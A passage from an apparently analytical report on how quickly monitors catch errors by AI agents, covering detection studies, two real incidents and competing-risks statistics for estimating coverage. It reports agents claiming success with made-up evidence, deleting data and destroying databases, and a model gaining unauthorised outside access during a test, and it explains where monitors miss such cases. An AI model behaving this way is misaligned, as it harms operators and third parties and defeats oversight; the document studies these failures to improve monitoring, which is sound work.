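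### A monitor that read unfinished runs

To test whether anyone could have caught the failures as they happened, Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 beginnings cut from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. With each beginning, the model was given either the task's name alone or the name and the task's main requirements, depending on the version of the test.

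| Type of decisive error | Lost runs flagged, task name only | Lost runs flagged, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a stated requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Acted on a false premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lacked the capability | 12% | 30% |
| Environment problem | 38% | 42% |
| **All types** | **18.2%** | **28.8%** |

Giving a monitor the requirements did little to help it detect problems in the environment, because these usually show up in the agent's behaviour. But a monitor can only detect a neglected requirement if it has been given that requirement. This matters because false premises caused 30.7% of the failures and neglected requirements 14.9%, compared with 9.4% for the environment. Giving a monitor the full task description is an easy improvement.

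When the monitor flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But its median lead time before lock-in was zero steps, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The wording of the task explains part of that gap. The monitor had to say whether a run was *already* lost, so a perfect monitor would have answered "no" until lock-in and given no early warnings. The result therefore doesn't show how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have spotted the underlying error if asked about it directly. The low recall is harder to explain this way, because even with the requirements the monitor missed more than 70% of the cases in which the run was already lost.

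The monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the early sections of successful runs, but false alarms add up when an operator checks often to keep T_d short. If the checks were independent, ten of them would interrupt 18% to 26% of successful runs at least once. The real figure may be lower, because errors in repeated checks of the same run are probably correlated.

### Finding a risky action as it happens

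In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on a question more relevant to T_d. They used language models to generate 400 agent runs with one to three risky steps each, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient, and 136 safe runs. People checked every run. The judges first read complete runs and decided whether the agent had done anything unsafe. In a second test, the risky runs stopped right after the first risky action, and the judges compared them with 400 partial runs that contained no risk.

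The published scores combine missed risks and false alarms, but the underlying counts can be calculated from them.

| Judge and material | Risky runs flagged | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, complete runs | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cut after the first risky action | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |
| GPT-5.5, complete runs | 342 of 400 (86%) | 55 of 136 (40%) |
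| GPT-5.5, cut after the first risky action | 180 of 400 (45%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Both judges recognised about half as many risky runs when they had to decide at the moment of the action. If that action is an irreversible payment, the relevant detection rate is closer to four in ten, and detection helps only if the monitor can block the payment. A buyer who saw only the results for complete runs would expect a rate of nearly nine in ten.

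Some of the drop is unrelated to timing. Both judges also flagged far fewer safe runs in the second test, so they were less likely to raise an alarm in general. An operator could raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Complete runs also give a judge more evidence, because they often contain further risky steps and the consequences of the first one. Since models generated most of the material and nobody intervened in a live run, the figures are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is in practice.

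Even when models judge a complete run, they have difficulty telling whether the agent failed its task. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed software-repair runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failures. The judges often came close to the first mistake without finding the exact step. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 22% of the failed software runs and came within three steps in 49%. That may be accurate enough for debugging, but three steps is longer than the typical window that Zhao and colleagues measured.

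Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labelled mistakes to judge every step of a run, and it located first mistakes better than much larger general models. They then used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Errors in these attempts don't have to be caught mid-run, because an operator can discard a failed attempt made in a disposable environment, though discarding it wouldn't undo outside effects such as a sent email. A version of Scout that flagged errors during a run could catch them before the harm is permanent, but that use remains untested.

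### Noticing an error and recovering from it

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in, the point at which the run was lost. In 24%, the agent realised that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In another 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, though some of them may well have revealed the error.

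Lock-in can also make an error harder to find. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own report is therefore most likely to be misled when the task can no longer be saved.

Recoveries in successful runs took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted 12. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a signal appears than on whether the agent acts on it.

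The effect is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. A successful run never reaches lock-in, so its agent has the whole run to respond, while the agent in a failed run often had only a step or two after the decisive error. Even if agents responded equally well in both groups, the response rate would therefore be lower in the failed runs. Responding in time was also not always enough, since 37% of the failed runs include a response while recovery was still possible.

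Rahman and colleagues studied the same problem from the first mistake onwards. Their 2,518 runs cover 1,851 terminal tasks, which they call computer use, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. People marked the first mistake, and language models then judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it. Much of the terminal material in both studies comes from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so their findings are not fully independent.

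Of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake. If both percentages cover the same runs, then in at least 31% the agent noticed the mistake but still failed. The counts from Zhao and colleagues give a similar recovery rate. About 433 of their successful runs contained an error, and so did all 1,184 failed runs, so roughly 27% of the runs with errors succeeded.

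The 30.5% recovery rate is not an estimate of C, because an agent can recover by luck without any flag or fail after a timely one. The rate also leaves out 588 runs that failed gradually, without a single identifiable mistake. Counting those as unrecovered would lower the rate to 20%.

The software-repair agents overlooked most of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, thanks to failing tests and error traces. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. They rarely got feedback on exactly what was wrong or whether a repair had worked.

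Within each type of task, agents that noticed a mistake recovered hardly more often than agents that did not. In computer use, agents recovered in 18% of runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of runs where they did not, and the difference in software repairs was no larger. Pooling all the runs would make noticing look harmful, because most of the runs where agents noticed a mistake were computer-use tasks, where recovery is rare either way.

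Either the agents noticed too late, or they noticed in time and could not repair the damage. Rahman and colleagues did not mark a point of no return, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If the agents noticed too late, they would need a faster detector. If they could not repair the damage, they would need more useful feedback or a better way to undo the error. The agents usually noticed a mistake only after the environment returned an error message, and caught it on their own in about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe the results on recovery and noticing as directional because they come from smaller samples than the study's other results.

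A check at the end of a run would not have solved the problem either, because the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

### Permanent damage that the task score missed

All of these windows concern the loss of a task. The best evidence on damage outside the task comes from a safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, who searched all their runs, including the solved ones, for unnecessary and dangerous actions. One judge model confirmed 65. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

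About 75% of the 65 actions were irreversible, so a detector that acts afterwards would have been too late for those. The agent did not acknowledge any risk in 97% of cases, which means a monitor triggered only by the agent's expressions of doubt would have missed nearly every case.

Detectors built to find task errors would also have struggled, because the annotators had labelled 54% of the dangerous steps as correct. They had judged whether each step helped to solve the task, and deleting someone else's data can help. A search for fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of the dangerous steps. So a monitor needs separate instructions to look for damage outside the task, and it has to read each action in context before it takes effect.

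Such actions were rare, at about one for every 39 runs. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The audit may have missed some, because the judges examined only candidates selected by a keyword scan. Even a rare action matters when an operator runs thousands of tasks, because at the audit's rate, 10,000 similar runs would contain nearly 200 irreversible actions.

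### Two incidents that took months to discover

Benchmarks measure the time to detection in steps, but in real use detection can take months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

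Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The company had taken more than two months to discover it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). After Anthropic told them, the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

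Whether detection came before harm in this case depends on which loss counts as harm. If the harm was sending false information to a police website, it happened in the same step as the error, and Anthropic detected it more than two months too late. If the harm would have been an investigator following a false lead, it never happened, because the website's filter labelled the tip as spam. Anthropic's own detection came far too late to stop an investigator from reading it. The spam label may count as a timely detection by a tool, although the tool belonged to the website and did not alert Anthropic. Anthropic states in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found of this and three other kinds had minimal real-world impact.

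The second incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the discovery to August, about seven months later. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one because the search that selected the transcripts had left out the set containing it.

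Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't establish what share of unknown incidents the search would find. Most of the delay came before any detector had read the right transcript, so it could have been shortened by reading transcripts as the runs happened, but not by reading them more accurately.

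Both delays come from incidents that somebody discovered. An undetected incident has a T_d at least as long as the time since it happened, so the typical delay may be longer than these two cases suggest.

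## Estimating effective coverage from logs

An operator has to estimate C for a particular agent from that agent's logs. This is harder than dividing the errors caught in time by all errors, because some runs stop before anyone can tell how an error would have ended, and some errors never enter the log because nobody found them. Statisticians have a standard way to handle runs that stop early. Missing errors are harder to deal with, because no formula can recover them from runs that nobody read.

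### The calculation, step by step

1. Take a random sample of runs, including successful ones, and mark where each error starts, using the rules set out earlier for start and end events.
2. For each error, record which ending came first (detected, harmed or harmless) and how many steps after the error it came.
3. If the run stopped before any of these, mark the episode as censored at its last step.
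4. For each step after the error, divide the number of detections by the number of episodes still open when the step began. This estimates the hazard of detection. Do the same for harm.
5. Multiply each hazard of detection by the probability that an error is still open when the step begins, and add up the results.

The total is the *cumulative incidence* of detection, the probability that an error is caught by a given step, before its damage becomes permanent. If the operator could follow every error to its end, this total would rise to C. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented episodes, none of them harmless.

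| Step | Open at start | Detected | Harmed | Run ended | Hazard of detection | Probability still open at start | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| **Total** | | **39** | **46** | **6** | | | **0.402** |

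Step 4 shows how the method handles censoring. After step 3, 21 errors were open, but six of those runs stopped with their errors unresolved, leaving 15 episodes under observation. The calculation still uses 0.21, the share of errors open after step 3, and assumes that the six would have gone on like the other 15.

By step 4, the cumulative incidence is 0.40 for detection and 0.47 for harm, which leaves a probability of 0.13 that neither has happened. C therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.53, depending on how many of the remaining errors are detected before they cause harm.

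Statisticians call this the Aalen–Johansen estimator. If no episode stops early, it equals the share of episodes that ended in detection, as *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* points out.

The assumption about the six runs fails if the errors stopped the runs. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 178 continuations because the system had killed a process, and most of these came from one task where the natural wrong repair is an endless loop. Treating such runs as censored would assume they were no worse than the rest. An operator can check how much this matters by counting all six as harmed and then all six as detected, which gives estimates of 0.39 and 0.45.

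Runs that crash for unrelated reasons still provide data up to their last recorded step, so a hazard estimate can include them as censored at that step. Zhao and colleagues instead left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally, mostly because of infrastructure problems.

### How precise is the estimate?

With 100 episodes, the standard error of the 0.402 estimate is about 0.05, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.51. Halving its width would take about 400 episodes. The interval is computed on the complementary log-log scale, log(−log(1 − F)), where F is the cumulative incidence. *Smooth semi‐nonparametric (SNP) estimation of the cumulative incidence function* recommends this scale because it keeps the limits between 0 and 1.

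The choice of variance formula matters in small samples. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* reports that, of six formulas statisticians have compared, the one in the widely available R package cmprsk did worst with 50 subjects or fewer, while a Greenwood-type formula matches the best of the six.

These formulas treat the episodes as independent, but several errors often come from the same task. If the 100 episodes came from 20 tasks with five errors each, and all five errors in a task always ended the same way, the sample would hold only as much information as 20 independent episodes, and the interval would be more than twice as wide. The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks with replacement a few thousand times and recalculate the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates is the interval.

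### Why harm is not censoring

A common mistake is to treat harmed episodes as censored, as if observation had stopped at the harm. The monitor in the table flags 20% of open errors at every step, so this method estimates that it flags 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of errors within four steps. The same method estimates that 60% cause harm in that time. These cannot be the probabilities that flagging or harm comes first, because they add up to more than 100%.

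*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such estimates describe an ideal world in which the other events do not exist. The 0.59 estimates the share of errors the monitor would flag within four steps if harm never occurred. That is a reasonable measure for a sandbox, but an operator whose agent can do harm needs the 0.40.

The gap between the two figures grows with the number of competing events. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events affect more than 10% of subjects or are at least as common as the event of interest. Both conditions hold here, with 46 harmed episodes and 39 detected ones.

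### What a log of first endings cannot reveal

Even for the sandbox, 0.59 is only one of the values consistent with the table. It is correct if T_d and T_h are independent and each step's check comes before its action. But the log doesn't contain what the monitor would have done with the 46 errors that caused harm first. If it would never have detected them, it would have flagged only 40% of all errors by step 4 even without harm. If it was about to flag every one of them, the figure would be 87%.

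David Cox noted this problem in 1959 for two competing events, and Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved it for any number. For every pair of dependent times, there is a pair of independent times that gives the same probabilities for which event comes first and when. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the log perfectly and still be wrong, however many episodes the log contains. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the true chance of surviving to age 8 with only one of two diseases present is 45%, but assuming independence would give 2%.

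Without an assumption about dependence, a log still sets limits. Peterson's bounds, which Lindqvist reviews, are

F_d(t) ≤ P(T_d ≤ t) ≤ F_d(t) + F_h(t)

Here F_d and F_h are the cumulative incidences of detection and harm, and the middle term is the share of errors the monitor would flag by step t if harm could not occur first. By step 4, this share is between 40% and 87%. By the same reasoning, between 47% and 87% of errors would do permanent damage within four steps if the operator switched the monitor off.

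The bounds also apply to the eventual detection probability c. From first endings alone, we can infer only that c is at least C, however long the log is.

An operator can still estimate C for the present agent and monitor, but predicting the effect of a change requires an assumption about dependence. Lindqvist adapts an example from Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, in which both observed hazards are constant. Suppose the log contains detections at a rate of 0.2 per step and harms at 0.1. If harm would also come at a constant rate without the monitor, that rate could be anything from 0.1 to just under 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.1, the most optimistic value. The true rate would be higher if the monitor mostly stops errors that were about to do damage, since without it those errors would all do damage.

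Measured features of the errors can narrow the range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which such features make both distributions recoverable. One of its models assumes that each feature multiplies a hazard by a fixed factor. But the features have to vary very widely, and the form of the model cannot be confirmed from the log.

### When warning signs come before failure

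Roger Cooke proposed an assumption called *random signs censoring* for cases like the earlier example of a maintenance crew watching a machine part for signs of wear. For an agent, it means that whether detection comes before the harm is independent of T_h, the time the harm takes or would have taken if the error had not been caught.

If this holds, the time to harm, T_h, has the same distribution among the errors that did harm as it would have had among the other errors without detection. An operator can therefore recover the whole distribution of T_h from the harmed episodes alone, but not the distribution of T_d.

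The assumption is plausible for a process that slowly fills a disk, if a warning always appears at 90% full and the monitor notices 70% of these warnings however long the disk took to fill. It is much less plausible when errors go undetected because the damage happens too quickly. Detection is then less likely when T_h is short, a dependence the assumption rules out.

Lindqvist and Skogsrud's *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Stochastic Processes* describes a partial check for random signs censoring. If it holds, then at every time after the start, the share of detected episodes that have ended should be higher than the share of harmed episodes that have. The paper applies this check to radios that an airline had removed from service, of which 218 had failed, 107 turned out to be working, and 44 had reached a limit of 630 hours. The condition seemed to hold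 after about 100 hours but was unclear before that.

In the table of 100 episodes, half of the detections came at step 1, compared with nearly two thirds of the harms. Under random signs censoring, the share at step 1 should be larger for detections, but 100 episodes are too few to rule out the assumption. Passing this check would not prove the assumption either, because other kinds of dependence can also produce the expected pattern.

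### Experiments that supply the missing times

An agent's log often continues after the harm, whereas a patient's death ends any chance of observing a later relapse. In the git run, the error message appeared 17 steps after the task was lost. For many harmed episodes, an operator who keeps reading past the harm can record the times of both harm and detection from the same log. If a monitor only reads transcripts, the operator can also run it on an old log, showing it one more step at a time.

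The time to harm is harder to observe when detection comes first, because the flag usually changes what the agent does next. In a sandbox, the operator can log the flag without telling the agent and let the run continue until the harm would have happened. The operator then has both times for the same error and can measure their dependence. But the sandbox has to imitate the harm realistically, and a visible disaster may trigger a flag that would not otherwise have been raised.

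An operator can also use restarts like those of Shen and colleagues to measure the missing time to harm, T_h, by starting them just after an error that the monitor caught and turning the monitor off. Repeating the restarts for each of several errors shows how much of the variation in T_h comes from chance and how much from differences between errors.

An operator who plants errors deliberately knows how many there are and when each began, including those that nobody finds. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted faults in simulated shop and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the airline's system falsely reported that it had changed a reservation. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence against the report appeared before the agent first used it in 17 of these runs, afterwards in 27, and never in 57.

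The agent decides when to look at the reservation again, so the timing depended heavily on the model. Evidence came before first use in all 29 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and in none of the 30 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, and the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero. A detection hazard measured on one agent may therefore be useless for another, even for the same error.

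Planted errors also make it possible to subtract the flags a judge would have raised without an error. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

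Planted errors rarely occur in the same proportions as natural ones, so an operator should estimate C separately for each type of planted error and then weight the estimates by how common each type is in real runs.

### Mixing loud and silent errors

Suppose half of an agent's errors are loud, meaning they soon produce an error message and do damage slowly. The other half are silent and do damage quickly. The hazards of detection and harm are constant within each type.

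| | Detection rate | Harm rate | C now | C with detection twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud errors | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Silent errors | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| **True value for the mixture** | – | – | **0.55** | **0.64** |
| Averaging the rates first | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Rates from the pooled log | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Averaging the rates first gives 0.69 instead of 0.55. The higher figure is correct only for the first moment after an error, when half of the open errors are still loud. Loud errors end sooner, so silent ones soon make up most of those still open.

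The last row divides the number of detections, and the number of harms, by the total number of steps that errors spent open. This method gives the right C for today's mixture, as does the cumulative incidence. But the method overestimates the gain from faster detection, because most of the errors that escape are silent and doubling a very low detection rate does little for them.

Mixing error types also makes T_d and T_h dependent, even if they are independent within each type. An error that takes a long time to flag is probably silent, and a silent error probably does its damage quickly.

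Comparing early endings with late ones can reveal such a mixture. Here detections make up 69% of the endings in the first moments but only 27% by step 10. An operator who sees such a change should estimate C separately for each type of error. The types must be defined by features visible when the error occurs, such as which tool the agent used, because sorting errors by whether anyone noticed them would bias the estimates.

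If there are too few episodes of each error type for separate tables, a regression can pool them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a logistic regression to data with one row for each agent at each step to estimate how experimental conditions change the hazard. The same method would work for error types, with one regression for detection and one for harm.

### Errors that never reach the sample

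A sample of failed runs leaves out most of a detector's successes, so it can greatly understate C. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 errors in time. After these catches, 50 runs succeed and 10 fail for other reasons, while the 40 uncaught errors all lead to failure. In the failed runs, the monitor caught only 10 of 50 errors, so C appears to be 0.20 instead of 0.60. This bias is easy to recognise because the sample contains no successful runs.

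C usually looks too high when the log is missing errors that nobody found. One sign of this is that nearly every episode in the log contains a flag or obvious damage. An operator can estimate how many errors are missing by reading a random sample of the runs that seemed fine. For example, suppose an automatic scan marks 100 of 1,000 runs as suspicious, and reviewers find 60 errors in them. If they also read a random 90 of the other 900 runs and find 6 errors, there are probably about 60 errors in those 900 runs, so the scan alone would have missed about half of all errors.

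Each error from the unsuspicious runs then counts ten times. *Crude incidence in two-phase designs in the presence of competing risks* extends the cumulative incidence estimate to samples like this. The confidence interval has to include the extra uncertainty from reading only some of the runs. Reviewers also miss errors, and planting a few known errors in the runs they read gives a rough idea of how many they miss.

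Spot checks distort the estimate in the opposite direction from a scan for obvious errors. A reviewer who checks running agents at random moments is more likely to find errors that stay open longer. In the mixture above, a silent error stays open for 4 steps on average and a loud one for 1.8, so about 69% of the errors found this way would be silent. If the reviewer followed these errors until each was caught or its damage became permanent, the estimated C would be 0.42 instead of 0.55.

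This problem shows in the data if errors found by spot checks lasted longer than errors found in runs that someone read in full. The remedy is to find out when each error began but count it as open only from the step where the reviewer found it. An error found at its fifth step would then add nothing to the first four rows of the table.

### Doubtful starts and endings

Recording the start of an error a few steps early or late does not change C, as long as the episode stays in the sample. But recording it late can remove episodes. Suppose reviewers of the 100 episodes placed every start one step too late and discarded the 50 errors that had already ended. The cumulative incidence of harm by the original step 4 would fall from 0.47 to 0.34, while the cumulative incidence of detection would stay at 0.40.

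Harm that comes before its supposed cause and disagreement between reviewers are both clear signs that the start of an error has been marked too late. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two most similar judges from different model generations chose the same step in only 21 of 57 runs. Repeating the calculation with the earliest and latest plausible starts shows how much this uncertainty affects the result.

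How a case ended can also be unclear, for instance if the monitor and the mail server keep different clocks and nobody can tell whether the flag or the email came first. Guessing would bias the result if reviewers tend to favour the monitor. Craiu and Duchesne (2004), in *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model*, deal with the same problem in machines whose cause of failure is unclear. They examine some of these cases more closely and use the results to estimate how the rest divide. An operator can choose which cases to examine by their timing, but not by a hunch about how they ended. If the two hazards stay in a fixed ratio, the operator cannot estimate the division without examining some of the unclear cases.

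Harmless errors need their own column in the table. Treating them as censored would assume that they could still be detected or do damage later, which inflates both cumulative incidences. Leaving them out inflates C too. In the earlier example of 100 errors, excluding the 25 harmless ones would raise the range for C from 50–55% to 67–73%.

A log with no harmless errors has probably left some out. The number recorded also depends on who labels the runs. When Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs as a test, two of the judge models each marked a mistake in eight of them, while the human annotator marked a mistake in only one. Using the models' labels would add many more harmless errors to the log and lower C, even though the agent and the monitor had done the same things.

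## Choosing between faster detection and higher eventual detection

An operator who can estimate C can use it to choose between detectors. Suppose errors take 10 steps on average to do permanent damage. A thorough detector eventually flags 99% of them but takes 20 steps on average, while a fast one flags 80% in an average of 2 steps. The fast detector catches 67% of errors before the damage is permanent, compared with 33% for the thorough one.

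### Where the two detectors break even

With constant hazards, the earlier formula for C also works with average times instead of rates. If M is the average time to harm and L is the average time a detector needs for the errors it can flag, then

C = c × M / (M + L)

This gives 0.99 × 10/30 for the thorough detector and 0.80 × 10/12 for the fast one. They are equally good when

0.99 / (M + 20) = 0.80 / (M + 2)

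Multiplying out gives 0.19M = 14.02, so M is about 74 steps. The thorough detector catches more errors in time only if errors take longer than that, on average, to do permanent damage.

| Average time to harm | C, thorough detector | C, fast detector | C, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 steps | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 30 steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 74 steps | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
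| 200 steps | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that the two detectors work independently. When harm takes 10 steps, adding the fast detector to the thorough one raises C by 0.41. Adding the thorough detector to the fast one raises C by only 0.08, because it catches most of the remaining errors too late. The independence assumption matters little in this example, since C would still be 0.73 even if the thorough detector never flagged an error first, except for errors the fast one cannot detect.

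The break-even point depends on the shapes of the hazards. If each detector always took exactly its average time, the thorough one would catch more errors before harm only when the mean time to harm exceeded 84 steps. If detection had a constant hazard but harm always came at a fixed deadline, the thorough one would catch more whenever the deadline was later than 33 steps.

### How much each improvement can add

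A percentage increase in c always raises C by at least as much as the same percentage increase in the detection rate δ, so speed does not always matter more than thoroughness. Raising c by 1% raises C by 1%, while raising δ by 1% raises C by μ/(δ + μ) of a percent, which is 0.67% for the thorough detector and 0.17% for the fast one.

The case for speed is that latency often has more room to improve than c. The thorough detector's c can rise by only one percentage point, whereas its average latency of 20 steps could fall to 10 or to 2. An operator can often cut latency severalfold by running the same check more frequently or as soon as a tool returns its result. The next table shows what each detector would gain from a perfect score on one measure if the other stayed the same.

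| | Thorough detector | Fast detector |
|---|---|---|
| C now | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C if it could flag every error, at its present speed | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| C if it flagged errors at once, with its present c | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Nearly all of the thorough detector's possible gain would come from faster detection. The fast detector could gain slightly more from better coverage than from more speed. In general, faster detection offers the larger possible gain when L/M is greater than (1 − c)/c. For the thorough detector, L/M is 2 and (1 − c)/c is 0.01; for the fast one, they are 0.20 and 0.25.

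### When eventual detection should win

Higher eventual detection can be worth a delay when harm is slow, a case included in the table of break-even values. For example, if nobody will read an agent's report until the end of the week, an overnight review by a careful model may be the better choice. The delay can also be worthwhile when damage keeps growing, as described earlier.

C doesn't count errors discovered after they have done their damage, but an operator may still need to know about them. A company may have to tell customers that an agent leaked their data, or may want to fix the instruction behind the leak before the next run. Anthropic discovered the false police tip late, but could still inform the police.

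Suppose that finding an error too late is worth a fraction v of catching it in time. The value of a detector is then C + v(c − C). With harm at 10 steps, this is 0.33 + 0.66v for the thorough detector and 0.67 + 0.13v for the fast one, so the thorough detector has the higher value if v is above 0.64. That is unlikely for a deleted database but quite possible for a mistake that the agent will repeat in thousands of later runs.

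The operator can often use both a fast detector to monitor the run in progress and a thorough one to check the transcript afterwards, when detection no longer needs to be fast.

### The price of false alarms

A detector can usually catch errors sooner by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of healthy runs that last 100 steps. To interrupt only 5% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,950 steps. If false alarms cluster in the same runs, the same rate interrupts fewer runs.

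Comparing detectors that have different false-alarm rates can therefore mislead. Suppose the fast detector interrupts 63% of healthy runs and the thorough one interrupts 5%. The operator raises the fast detector's alarm threshold until it also interrupts 5%, which lowers its c to 0.50 and raises its average latency to 4 steps. Its C falls from 0.67 to 0.36, barely above the thorough detector's 0.33, and the break-even point falls from 74 steps to 12.

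The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how common errors are. At two errors per 100 steps, the original fast detector prevents about 0.67 more harms per 100-step run than the thorough one, if every uncaught error does harm. If it also causes one more false alarm per run, it is still the better choice as long as a false alarm is less than about two thirds as bad as a harm. If the agent makes only one error per 10,000 steps, a false alarm has to be less than about 1/300 as bad as a harm.

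### Why waiting for more evidence can fail

Detectors can reduce false alarms by adding up evidence until the total crosses a threshold, the usual method of quickest detection. The best-known rule of this kind, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), calculates the total S_t as

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is what the detector observes at step t, p₁ is how likely that observation is after an error, and p₀ is how likely it is in a healthy run. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the logarithm is on average negative before the change and positive after it. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero in a healthy run and tends to climb after an error.

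A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer climb. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard result for rare false alarms:

average delay ≈ log γ / D

γ is the average number of steps between false alarms in a healthy run, and D is the average evidence gained per step after the error. If D is 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10/0.5, or about 4.6 steps. That is a small price if harm takes hundreds of steps. But at a harm rate of 0.1 per step, only 63% of the errors that are still repairable would stay so for another 4.6 steps.

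CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate, which is a different goal from catching errors before a deadline. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, studied the extreme case in which an alarm counts only if it comes at the first observation after the change. The best rule in that case is the much simpler Shewhart test, which uses only the latest observation.

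Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, extended the problem to cases where an alarm counts only if it comes within a short window. In one of their simulations, readings average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm must come within two observations of the change to succeed. The table gives the lowest chance of success across five start times for the change.

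| Rule | About 20 steps between false alarms | About 100 steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, latest reading only | 0.452 | 0.176 |
| CUSUM | 0.432 | 0.099 |
| Rule designed for the two-step window | 0.455 | 0.192 |

When the operator tolerates frequent false alarms, the three rules hardly differ. If false alarms have to be rarer, CUSUM catches little more than half as many changes as the rule without memory, because its sum rarely reaches the higher threshold in two steps. The tailored rule does best by using only the last two readings. In another simulation, a single reading could multiply the likelihood ratio by at most five. Two readings could therefore raise it from its starting point to at most 25, so a CUSUM detector with a threshold above 25 could not respond in time to a change at the start.

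The best rule in the table catches only 19% of changes at the lower false-alarm rate, so an operator who faces quick harm will gain more from clearer evidence than from a better rule for combining it. If the readings rose to 2 instead of 1, the Shewhart test would catch 61% of changes within two steps at the same false-alarm rate, up from 18%. The conflict disappears when the change is very large. Moustakides calculates that with a shift of about six standard deviations, the Shewhart test matches CUSUM even with 1,000 steps between false alarms, and both respond almost immediately.

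### An accumulating monitor on agent runs

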